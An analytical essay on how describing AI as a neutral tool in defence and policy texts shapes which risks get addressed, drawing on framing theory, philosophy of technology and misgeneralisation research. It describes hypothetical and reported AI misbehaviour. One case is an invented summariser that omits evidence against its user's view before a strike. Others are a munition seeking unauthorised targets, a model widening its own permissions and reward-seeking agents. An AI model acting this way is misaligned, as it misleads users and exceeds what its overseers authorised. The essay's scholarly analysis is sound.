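# The neutral-tool framing of AI in defence and policy documents, and its effect on which risks are addressed

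## The neutral-tool framing and the claim made about it

The neutral-tool framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) as an instrument with no aims or tendencies of its own, so that good or harm comes from whoever uses it. Armed forces, governments and AI companies often write about AI this way. They typically write that AI can save lives or take them depending on who uses it, and then discuss criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Critics object that such passages leave out another source of harm, the model itself, which is the trained program at the core of an AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

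The objection starts from how developers make these systems. They set an objective and let training adjust the model until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so the resulting behaviour may differ from what they intended. The security news outlet HSToday concluded from this that questions of control, such as whether AI decisions match human goals, are less prominent in discussions of risk than "threats from nefarious actors" but could be as dangerous or more so. Critics of the neutral-tool framing go further and argue that the wording itself helps to keep attention on misuse.

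### Three uses of the framing

The statement "AI is a tool" can do quite different jobs in a policy text. It can be a description, a factual claim that AI has no tendencies of its own. It can be a specification, a demand that people build or buy models without such tendencies. Or it can be a rule of responsibility, under which a human being always answers for the outcome, whatever the machine is like. Some invented sentences show the difference:

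- Description: "The software has no preferences and returns what the operator asks for."
- Specification: "The supplier shall deliver a model that favours no course of action over another."
- Rule of responsibility: "The commander answers for every strike, whatever software recommended it."

A document can include the description, the specification or the rule of responsibility without the other two. Suppose a procurement office writes: "Language models pick up leanings in training that nobody chose. The supplier shall find and remove them before delivery, and the commander answers for every strike." The office accepts the specification and the rule of responsibility but denies the description. If the description were true, the contract would not need a clause requiring the supplier to remove leanings. Another office might write: "The software has no leanings. Where nobody could have foreseen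 its output, nobody is to blame." This office accepts the description but rejects the rule of responsibility. A third office might accept only the rule, asking for a model with leanings, such as one that refuses any order to attack civilians, while still holding the commander responsible for what happens.

The rule of responsibility has long been part of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where states adopted the guiding principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States argued that "smart" weapons can no more violate the law of war than "dumb" ones can. It also warned against describing such weapons in human terms, because this could wrongly suggest that the people using them are less responsible. These positions are compatible with the view that the machine has tendencies. In the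 same paper, the United States said that the lawfulness of relying on a machine's assessment depends partly on how accurately and consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones. The negotiators' later draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, likewise includes both the rule and measures against bias in data sets and against automation bias, the human habit of trusting machine output too readily.

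The United States also proposed the conclusion that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions is not, as such, a violation of the law of war. A state could therefore follow the rule and hold every commander answerable for every decision, and civilians could still be killed without anyone breaking the law. Preventing those deaths requires engineering and testing, which the United States asked for separately.

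The word "tool" is a poor guide to any of this. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, warned that even the most advanced AI "tools can unpredictably fail" and cripple the systems around them. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends the tool view as a way of keeping people in charge, but adds that tools encode a logic of their own, which may erode their users' autonomy and privacy. Both use the word without the neutrality. (Whether any artefact can be neutral is an old dispute in the philosophy of technology, where the view that artefacts are mere means to human ends goes by the name of instrumentalism.)

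The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is a harder case. The essay presents AI as a tool people can and should keep under control, but it discusses misalignment by name, so the tool view has not hidden the risk, though it does affect the remedy. The essay treats catastrophic misalignment as speculative and puts the main defence "downstream" of the model, in hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, as it does for misuse.

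### Misuse, accidents and harm that starts in the model

Misuse is harm that a person or state deliberately causes with an AI system, for example by forging a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a bomb. Model-originated risk is unintended harm that comes from how a model behaves. It covers dispositions, misgeneralisation and unwanted autonomous action, which overlap in practice.

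A disposition is a stable tendency of a trained model to behave in a certain way across situations, such as agreeing with its user. Misgeneralisation occurs when a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. For example, a model trained to plan safe routes for supply convoys in a country where the safe roads all happen to be paved may learn to look for paved roads. In another country, it would still be good at finding paved roads, but it would choose them even if they were mined. Unwanted autonomous action is a step that nobody asked for or authorised, such as a model widening its own permissions on a computer network to finish a task faster. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system.

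An older scheme comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who reported in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident means harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. They proposed adding structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people act. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one reading, its interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

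Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that each perspective leads to a different remedy. People who think about misuse try to change a malicious person's motives or access, while people who think about accidents try to make engineers more careful and competent. People who think about structure turn to shared norms and institutions, since changing one person's behaviour may not remove the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its rivals.

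Most model-originated risks belong under accidents in this scheme. That counts against the simplest version of the critics' story, because harm from unintended system behaviour already made up half of the usual classification by 2019. Still, these risks differ from the typical accident in that literature, which was a car misreading its surroundings. A model can read its surroundings well and work skilfully towards the wrong end. *AI as Normal Technology* separates misalignment from accidents roughly on the grounds that a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what people wanted. "Accident" also suggests a single event, whereas a disposition can produce the same error in every unit that uses the model.

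Alignment, the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend, is an ambiguous term in policy texts. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses the European Union's AI Act as its example. The Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but its discussion of auditing does not distinguish between the phrase's possible meanings, even though auditing a model for demographic bias requires very different methods from auditing its ability to copy itself. A document that mentions alignment may therefore be referring to almost any failure that originates in the model, or to none in particular.

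Distinguishing misuse from misalignment also matters in practice, because a policy that addresses only one of these risks can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who intends harm.

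In weapons policy, autonomy means selecting and engaging targets without further human input. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system in those terms. The definition concerns the human's part in the process, not whether the machine's behaviour matches anyone's intention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition. The Harpy was doing what its makers intended when it hunted radars. A language model that only writes summaries has no autonomy in this sense, but it may still slant every summary it writes.

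*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles before it strikes, whose software "creatively" seeks targets outside its authorisation. A rule that keeps a human in the firing decision would catch that failure if the human notices it. It offers much less protection when the human relies on the model's own summary.

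### What a frame does

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news, in which coverage presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

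In the neutral-tool framing, the problem is harmful use, the cause is a malicious or careless user, who also bears the blame, and the remedy is some mixture of access controls, usage rules and training. Entman stresses that frames also work by omission. He observes that before the 1991 war with Iraq, leading American politicians debated whether to fight at once or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, and proposals for it had little chance of influencing policy. If the critics are right, proposals to test models for bad dispositions also have little chance wherever policymakers discuss AI only as a tool.

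Psychologists use a narrower notion, the framing effect, which is a change in judgement caused by how something is described when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the programme certain to save 200 people. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent did. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the two descriptions of the disease programmes are equivalent, whereas "a tool with no leanings" and "a model that tends to agree with its user" make incompatible claims. A reader whose view shifts between the two AI descriptions may have believed what the text asserted.

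### One incident, two descriptions

Suppose an army intelligence section uses a language model to summarise reports on possible targets. A major believes that a building is a command post and asks the model to set out the evidence. Of the nine reports on file, six fit a command post and three suggest a clinic: ambulance traffic, an entry on an aid agency's list, and a photograph of a queue at the door. The summary covers only the six that fit a command post. The major approves a strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic.

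An inquiry could describe this as operator error. The major asked a leading question and did not open the source files. Under that description, the problem is a careless check, the cause is the major, and the judgement is negligence. The remedies would be discipline, better training and a rule that somebody must read the original reports, while other sections would continue to use the same model unchanged.

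The inquiry could also attribute the event to the model's disposition to drop evidence that conflicts with what its user seems to believe. On this account, the problem is slanted summaries, and the cause is the model's training, which may have rewarded answers that users liked. Blame extends to the developer and to the officials who bought the model without checking for this. The remedy is to warn the other sections and test the model, then retrain or withdraw it if the fault appears. Training the major would help only a little, because another officer who consults the same model may get the same incomplete summary.

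Browne and Bailey write that an analysis model should not consistently skew or omit information, and that a misaligned model can become "not just a neutral tool failure but an active liability".

The incident alone cannot show which description is right, and both may be. A single omission could also be plain unreliability. A tester could give the model the same nine reports many times, varying only whether the user expects a command post, expects a clinic, or states no view. If the omissions follow the user's belief, the model has the disposition, but if they occur at the same rate whatever the user says, it is merely a bad summariser. Investigators who consider only operator error have no reason to run this test. The rule of responsibility holds under either finding, since the major can answer for the strike while the model is sent back for testing. Experiments are needed to establish whether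 real models behave like the invented one.

### The claim in four links

The critics' claim is a chain, and each link needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The wording is present.** Close reading of official and company texts can establish this, provided the reader notes which of the three uses is in play. A hundred statements of the rule of responsibility would be no evidence that anyone believes the description.
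2. **The risks listed are skewed.** Counts across many documents show how often misuse and model-originated risks appear, but a skew needs a baseline. If misuse does most of the damage, it deserves most of the space. Tests of models help to set the baseline, and so do philosophical arguments about whether the description is true. Entman adds a caution about method: coders who merely tally statements miss how prominent each one is.
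3. **The wording causes the skew.** Experiments that give different wordings to otherwise similar readers bear on this most directly, though members of the public may not react as officials do. There is an obvious rival explanation. Officials who already regard misuse as the main danger would both call AI a tool and list misuse first, and the wording would then be a symptom.
4. **The skew changes what institutions do.** Here the evidence is the record of what ministries, armed forces and safety bodies bought, tested, funded and restricted. An office may test for failures that no strategy mentions, or ignore failures that every strategy lists.

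Entman warned that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" its influence on an audience, so the presence of the wording is not enough to establish its effects. For the last link, Stix and Maas (2021) similarly make a lasting effect plausible but do not measure it. In *Bridging the Gap*, they drew on the histories of nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence to argue that early framings of AI could lock policy into paths that are hard to leave later. They conceded that AI policy was too young for anyone to outline clearly what effect its own divisions were having.

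If the wording and the skew are both real but the first does not cause the second, rewriting the documents will accomplish nothing.

### Four questions for reading a document

The first question about any document is who or what its sentences name as the agent. "Commanders use the system to find targets" and "the system finds targets" can describe the same practice. A sentence with a human subject may express the neutral-tool description or only the rule that humans are responsible, and the reader has to tell which from the surrounding text. A machine subject is not always better. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues, contrary to critics of the neutral-tool framing, that a phrase such as "AI makes a decision" hides the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and acted on the output. Brookings recommends plain operational verbs such as "classify"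 and "rank", together with a named party who must test and monitor the system. Such language can also describe a system's disposition without attributing a mind to it or excusing anyone, as in "The model omits contrary reports more often when the user states a view".

The next question is who or what causes harm in the document's examples: an enemy, a careless operator, a developer, or a model that nobody misused. Examples often reveal more than definitions, because a document can define risk broadly but only give examples involving terrorists.

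The next question is which model-originated failures the document names. "Unintended behaviour" is a broad term that covers both a jammed sensor and a misgeneralised goal. A more specific description, such as "drops evidence against the user's view", gives a tester something to check for.

The last question is what remedy the document requires, who must carry it out, and by when. Usage policies and operator training apply to the user, while pre-deployment tests, retraining and withdrawal apply to the model. A document may call AI a tool throughout and still require somebody to look for bad dispositions before the system enters service. In that case the framing has done little damage to the written requirements, though practice may differ.

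## Arguments for and against treating AI as a neutral tool

The belief that tools are neutral is much older than AI. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, explains neutrality as a device having "no preference as between the various possible uses", so the user supplies the purpose. Feenberg's example is the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people kill people. Most philosophers of technology reject this view, called instrumentalism, but it is common outside philosophy, and most people who hold it have never had to argue for it. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who writes that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself, and that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas.

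Instrumentalism, the view that technology is a neutral tool, is doubtful in the case of AI. If it is true of AI, documents that call AI a tool describe it correctly, and there would seem to be a good reason for them to deal mostly with users. Even then, ignoring the machine would not be justified.

### Pitt's argument about artefacts

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, has given the neutrality thesis its fullest defence. Pitt holds that artefacts do not contain values, even though the people who make them have plenty. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in steps:

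1. If an artefact embodies values in any sense that is not trivial, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either embody no values at all or embody them only in a trivial sense.

The first premise draws on Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction means nothing unless it makes a tangible difference to people's lives. Pitt also defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. For the second premise, Pitt imagines the blueprint of a road bridge that critics call racist and asks them to point to the racism. The blueprint shows the height of the span and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks the height as a value and the depth as engineering. People also read different values into the same object. The Virginia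 Tech football stadium means prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

Miller disputes both premises, arguing first that values can be present but go unnoticed. For example, high bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, but other passers-by see only a bench. Miller also proposes a test for finding values: an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason. The bars would fail this test if they also served as armrests. Heyndels finds Miller's replies unconvincing but reaches the same conclusion, arguing that Pitt treats artefacts as lumps of matter when nobody can explain what makes something a bench without mentioning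 its function and its makers' intentions. Someone who can identify an artefact's function, including a harmful one that nobody intended, can often identify its value as well.

Pitt's thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one counterexample would refute it. For the same reason, a procurement officer could not infer from its refutation that any particular system embodies values.

The blueprint challenge keeps some force when the artefact is a trained model. Its parameters are billions of numbers, and someone reading them would not find a value. But testers can learn what a model tends to do by running it. In the invented case of the major and the clinic, they would vary the user's stated belief and count the reports the model omitted. Pitt could accept whatever they found, because a tendency to leave out contrary evidence is not an endorsement of anything. He could therefore be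 entirely right about values even if the model had a disposition that got people killed. The neutral-tool framing also claims that the system has no tendencies of its own, which Pitt's argument does not support.

### Bias in the design

The best-known objections to instrumentalism concern decisions that people made before anyone used the device. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, tells the story of Robert Moses, who built some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Twelve-foot buses could not pass under them, which kept poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transit off the parkways and limited their access to Jones Beach. Historians have disputed this story. In another of Winner's cases, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines for a Chicago factory in the 1880s. The machines made worse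 castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then it had used them to break the skilled workers' union.

In both stories, somebody wanted the harm and built a device to cause it. This resembles misuse, but by the builder instead of the user. A policymaker convinced by these examples would investigate the people who commissioned a system, but would have no particular reason to test the system for behaviour those people didn't expect.

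The tomato harvester comes closer to the AI case because nobody planned the harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester worked as intended, and the damage came from introducing it into a particular economy, so the case fits what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk. Winner does anticipate the critics of AI documents in one respect, by warning that people whose vocabulary covers only "tools and uses" will miss much that matters in a design.

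Feenberg classifies theories of technology by whether they treat technology as neutral or value-laden, and as autonomous or under human control. Instrumentalism holds that technology is neutral and under human control. Feenberg's own critical theory agrees that people control technology but holds that it is value-laden, so societies can choose among technologies that bring different ways of life. Feenberg calls technology "autonomous" if people cannot decide how it develops next. This differs from the usage in weapons policy, since technology could be autonomous in Feenberg's sense even if every machine were entirely passive.

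A short essay on Feenberg's university site, *On Guns and other Devices*, applies the theory to firearms. Guns let an untrained commoner kill a samurai, which helps to explain why Japan's rulers collected them and brought gun makers under control in the seventeenth century. Although Feenberg is a critic of instrumentalism, the essay grants that guns are neutral in his narrow sense, because they "do not prefer to kill either cops or robbers". A trained model that picks out suspects may not be neutral even in this sense, because it may flag one group more often than another on the same evidence, although nobody told it to.

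Design and training can overlap. A company might deliberately train a model to recommend the company's own products, which would make the bias both learned and designed. Whether a risk is model-originated depends on whether anyone intended the behaviour.

### Effects on the user

A tool may also change the person who uses it. Some philosophers argue that carrying a gun turns its owner into a potential gunman, but people experience carrying one differently. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of mandatory military service and found that it felt like a heavy broomstick, whereas the educator Geoffrey Canada remembered feeling like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx.

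The case against treating military AI as a neutral tool includes Schwarz's argument, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, that such systems gradually de-skill soldiers as moral agents. The software nominates targets faster than soldiers can check them, and its interface prompts soldiers to act. They come to judge decisions by speed and efficiency and get less practice at weighing right and wrong. Schwarz draws on Missy Cummings's research into automation bias, which found that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, especially when time is short.

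Schwarz is also sceptical of technical remedies. Ron Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed an "ethical governor", software that checks a proposed strike against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then permits or blocks it. Two operators acting together can override it. Schwarz objects that the governor would not detect the error if the system had misclassified a fighter laying down arms as a legitimate target.

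The harm Schwarz describes could occur with a model that had no unwanted disposition, because operators may stop thinking for themselves even when the advice is good. The objection therefore relates indirectly to risks that originate in the model, though the effect could be large. A slanted summary does little damage if the major reads the original reports, but Schwarz gives reasons to expect that the major will not. Much of the evidence on interfaces comes from commercial products and video games, and Schwarz concedes that researchers have not studied military interfaces enough.

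### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Training raises a more direct problem for the tool view. *Mind the gap* (Gunkel, 2017) gives two examples from 2016. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves its makers had not foreseen. Thore Graepel, one of its makers, said the team created the data sets and the training algorithms, but the moves were "out of our hands". Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, kept learning from the people who talked to it on Twitter and elsewhere, and soon began to post racist messages.

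Microsoft's account of Tay is a small example of the emphasis on misuse that critics object to. The company first blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the chatbot. Two days after the launch, vice-president Peter Lee apologised but still treated the event as misuse, promising to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent". Users had abused Tay, but Tay also tended to adopt what strangers told it, and a program less prone to this would have withstood the same abuse.

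Gunkel concludes that designers can no longer foresee or fully control what systems such as AlphaGo and Tay do, which undermines the usual assumption that a machine only carries out what somebody programmed. He does not conclude that either system is a moral agent. Still, unpredictable behaviour may be harmless. AlphaGo's surprising moves served DeepMind's aim of winning. Only tests can show whether a model has tendencies that work against its users.

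*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models absorb the values implicit in human writing as they learn to imitate it, and so give ethical answers by default. The paper uses this to reject the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If the argument is right, AI is not neutral, and its lack of neutrality is a good thing. But the paper also explains that models select answers likely to satisfy their users. This could explain a summary that leaves out the clinic, since the major wanted to hear about a command post.

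### Keeping people accountable

Many defenders of the tool view care more about blame than about the metaphysics of artefacts. Clerks, ticket agents and students already blame "the computer" for mistakes. Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996, in a passage that Gunkel quotes, that people who accept this explanation tend to stop asking what any human did wrong. Deborah Johnson, who wrote a leading textbook on computer ethics, insists that computer systems will always be products of human decisions, however independently they behave.

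In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler applies the argument to command. Neither a rifle nor an algorithm intends to kill, Filler argues, so the intention must belong to the person who authorises force. Filler compares this person to a naval captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep at the time. Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and approval procedures let leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence.

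Others think that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over what these machines do to be fairly held responsible for it. Filler replies that any gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and that commanders who field a system they do not understand are culpable. This is convincing when the commanders could have discovered the problem, but less so when a supplier concealed the fault or the operator had seconds to decide. Schwarz borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a machine they barely control.

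The accountability argument supports the rule of responsibility well, but it does not support describing AI as a thing without tendencies. Filler discusses an algorithm that has learned from urban data to flag certain behaviours as hostile and then flags ordinary civilians in the countryside. Filler concludes that "the machine has not failed", and that the human who relied on its certification has. An engineer would call the same event a failure to generalise and would want to retrain the model. Filler's conclusion shows how a concern for responsibility can push the technical diagnosis aside, even when the author plainly understands the technical problem. Elsewhere in the chapter, Filler does apply requirements to the machine, ruling out any system whose behaviour commanders cannot reliably understand in the setting where they use it and adding that a simpler, more predictable one may be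 ethically preferable.

Treating AI as a neutral tool can make users accountable, but it may also excuse developers. Heyndels points out that developers can evade responsibility for what their products do by claiming the products are neutral.

### Doing without the word "AI"

The tool view is also a defence against hype. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that the impression of AI as a single, self-evident thing helps to attract investment, and that even fierce critics can strengthen this impression when they debate what "AI" will do. She proposes looking instead at particular techniques, where people use them and what effects they have there.

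Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about military AI in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They sort the systems called military AI into decision support, weapons, support for operations and administration, and show that an objection to one often does not apply to another. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for instance, combines image recognition, language processing and alerts that follow rules set by the user. Clearview AI's face recognition relies on a database of some ten billion images, and the main worries about it are its reliability and the legality of collecting the images. Wood and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to name the system they mean and the risks of deploying it.

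This advice counts against sweeping claims on either side, because "AI is a neutral tool" is as vague as "AI is a dangerous agent". The first claim may be true of MetaConstellation's alerts and false of its language processing. But a system has the same dispositions whether or not it is called "AI". The definition that Wood and colleagues adopt covers systems that learn from data, improve their own behaviour and influence people. Naming such a system precisely in a debate gives testers a clearer idea of what to examine.

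### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most influential recent case for the tool view. It also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Its thesis is a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The prediction depends on how long it takes for an invention to become a product, for people to adopt it and for organisations to adapt to it.

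Some people assume that superintelligent AI would be nearly impossible to control and therefore propose drastic measures, such as confining advanced models to a few trusted organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, these measures will make things worse by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. Given the uncertainty, they prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever its source, and policies that reduce the uncertainty. Their argument depends on how likely they are to be wrong about AI being normal, because resilience might come too late if a system could escape control before institutions had time to adapt.

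Whether AI is a normal technology is still disputed. The critic who writes as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that that view is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology might have. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats the question as fundamental to the whole debate. Neither settles whether harm will come from users or from models, because how transformative a technology is does not determine whether it reliably does what its users intend.

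Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to the thesis since. In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology, and announced a book for 2027. The newsletter's 2026 essays apply the framework to legal services and coding agents, and one argues that AI will not replace software engineers. In a March 2024 piece, they compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that "can't be used for bad things", which the essay also treats as hopeless. That comparison concerns only misuse, but in February 2026 the newsletter announced their paper on the reliability of AI agents, which measures the gap between what agents can do and how dependably they do it. Two of the best-known advocates of the tool view are thus studying failures that can occur without a malicious user.

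### Tool AI as a design goal

Some people use "tool" to mean a kind of AI that developers ought to build. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). For Karnofsky, tools and agents both calculate which action would do best by some measure of success. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the calculation, the likely consequences and the alternatives, and lets the person decide. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI might also take this form, and that researchers who worried about dangerous agents had neglected the possibility.

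Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems would not remain tools. An agent acts faster and more cheaply than a tool that must wait for human approval, so companies that use agents will outcompete those that use tools. Agents also learn better, and are better even at answering questions, because they can choose which data to examine, how long to think about a problem and which outside software to consult.

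Events have favoured Gwern's prediction about the market, as the reliability paper on agents illustrates. Military competition adds a similar pressure. Filler reports that the perceived race with China makes speed seem necessary for survival. Filler also reports that the United States and several allies increasingly define human control by whether a system stays within the commander's intent, without requiring that a person can interrupt each decision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues set goals with some independence while people still determine its objectives and limits. The term avoids attributing human motives to software, but it assumes that the system's objectives are the ones people gave it, which is disputed when a model misgeneralises.

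Karnofsky's proposal would reduce unwanted autonomous action, because a system that only gives advice cannot give itself more permissions. But it would not stop a system's disposition from slanting that advice, as happened with the major's summariser, which was a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

### Metaphors in AI policy

Matthijs Maas, in *AI is Like…* (2023), collected 55 metaphors used for AI in law and policy. Maas argues that a metaphor can influence how engineers imagine a technology, which questions academics and regulators ask about it, and how judges apply old rules to it. The evidence comes largely from legal history, including disputes over the internet in which the choice of analogy affected the outcome. These cases make the influence plausible, but each outcome had many other causes, and experiments on readers can better isolate the effect of wording.

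*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the stronger claim that governments legislate "as if AI were a tool" while some systems already function as actors in society. It describes an "analogy trap" in which regulators treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because the law already has categories for those. The European Union's AI Act, for example, assigns most systems to risk tiers according to their context of use. The paper also cites an MIT mapping project that found that regulation concentrates on the deployment and monitoring of AI, after developers have made the important design choices. It proposes that institutions treat certain AI systems as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, states and enterprises, without assuming that the systems are conscious or deserve rights.

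The accusation is too broad, as the paper's own examples show. Officials who compare AI to nuclear plants or aircraft have called for testing and certification before deployment, and the paper cites the UK's AI Security Institute as an example. Those officials regard AI as an instrument and still want somebody to examine the model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also worry most about concentrated power and the control of information. These harms are different from the ones at issue here, and could follow from AI systems that do exactly what their owners want.

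### From "AI is a tool" to "only misuse matters"

Hammers lose their heads and brakes fail. Governments regulate aircraft, lifts and medicines largely because these can kill people who use them properly. The law of tools reflects this, since a harmful machine raises questions about a producer's defective design as well as an operator's malpractice. So the step from "AI is a tool" to "only misuse matters" needs another premise:

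1. AI is a tool with no aims of its own.
2. Unless somebody misuses it, a tool does what people intend, or fails only in ways that ordinary quality control will catch.
3. So misuse is the only AI risk that needs a policy of its own.

The argument depends on its second premise, which is an empirical claim about reliability. The premise is roughly true of a screwdriver. It became true of lifts only after engineers had learned how lifts fail and inspectors had begun to check for those failures. It is doubtful for a trained model, because developers cannot list the possible failures in advance, and an incomplete summary may look complete to the officer who reads it. The premise could still become true of a particular model, but only after enough testing.

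Careful defenders of the tool view do not rely on this premise. Filler worries about mismatched training data, Narayanan and Kapoor study unreliable agents, and the United States has discussed accidents and malfunctions in the weapons talks. If the word "tool" does mislead readers, it must do so less explicitly, by leading them to assume the second premise without noticing. That is a psychological claim, which philosophical argument cannot establish.

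### Other reasons to emphasise misuse

A document that calls AI a tool may concentrate on misuse for reasons other than that wording, such as the legal mandate of the body that wrote it. Criminal courts punish people, and an agency required by statute to keep weapons from terrorists will write about terrorists whether or not it calls AI a tool. If mandates explain the emphasis on misuse, a product-safety regulator that also calls AI a tool should write mainly about defects.

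Armed forces exist to deal with adversaries. According to Filler, the fear of falling behind China encourages commanders to field systems before anyone fully understands their limits. That fear could lead a headquarters to give model failures less priority even if everyone there thought of AI as an unruly agent. Defence documents would then emphasise hostile states more than civilian documents do, even when both use identical language about tools.

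Misuse can also be easier to test for than a model's dispositions. An evaluator can ask a model for instructions to make a nerve agent and record whether it refuses, although judging whether the instructions would help a real attacker takes much more work. Finding a disposition requires many matched cases that differ in a single respect, and the model may still behave differently outside the test. If officials write about what they can measure, they will probably pay more attention to dispositions as testing methods improve, even if they continue to call AI a tool.

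Suppliers also have a commercial interest in how AI is described. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay published with IEET, a technology-ethics institute, observes that the neutrality thesis gives "great succour to inventors and engineers" because it seems to absolve them of responsibility. But companies also profit from making their products sound powerful and independent, as Suchman's argument about investment implies. If a company called its product an "agent" in its advertisements and a "tool" in its liability clauses, that would be good evidence that it chose its words to suit its interests.

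Such an interest could explain where the wording came from, but the wording could still do harm. A supplier's lawyers might choose "tool" to limit liability, and an official might later copy the word into a national strategy. Even without knowing the lawyers' reasons, the official may come to think that only the user needs watching.

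## Tests of whether models cause harm nobody intended

Officials who think only the user needs watching are right if models do only what their users and developers intend. Researchers can test this by giving a model a task with no instruction to do harm and recording what it does. Most of the recent tests involve agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with access to files, software or the internet.

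### The coin at the end of the level

In the textbook case of misgeneralisation, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a small agent to play a video game by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The agent scored by reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

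The agent's training record could not have shown whether it had learned to run right or to fetch the coin, because in training the two had been the same behaviour. Testing it on more levels of the same kind would have produced only successes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case in medicine, in which a program seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. The usual fix is to add training examples in which the two goals require different behaviour, such as levels with the coin in the middle.

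That agent was tiny by today's standards, so the experiment could not show how often large language models misgeneralise.

### Models that side with their grader

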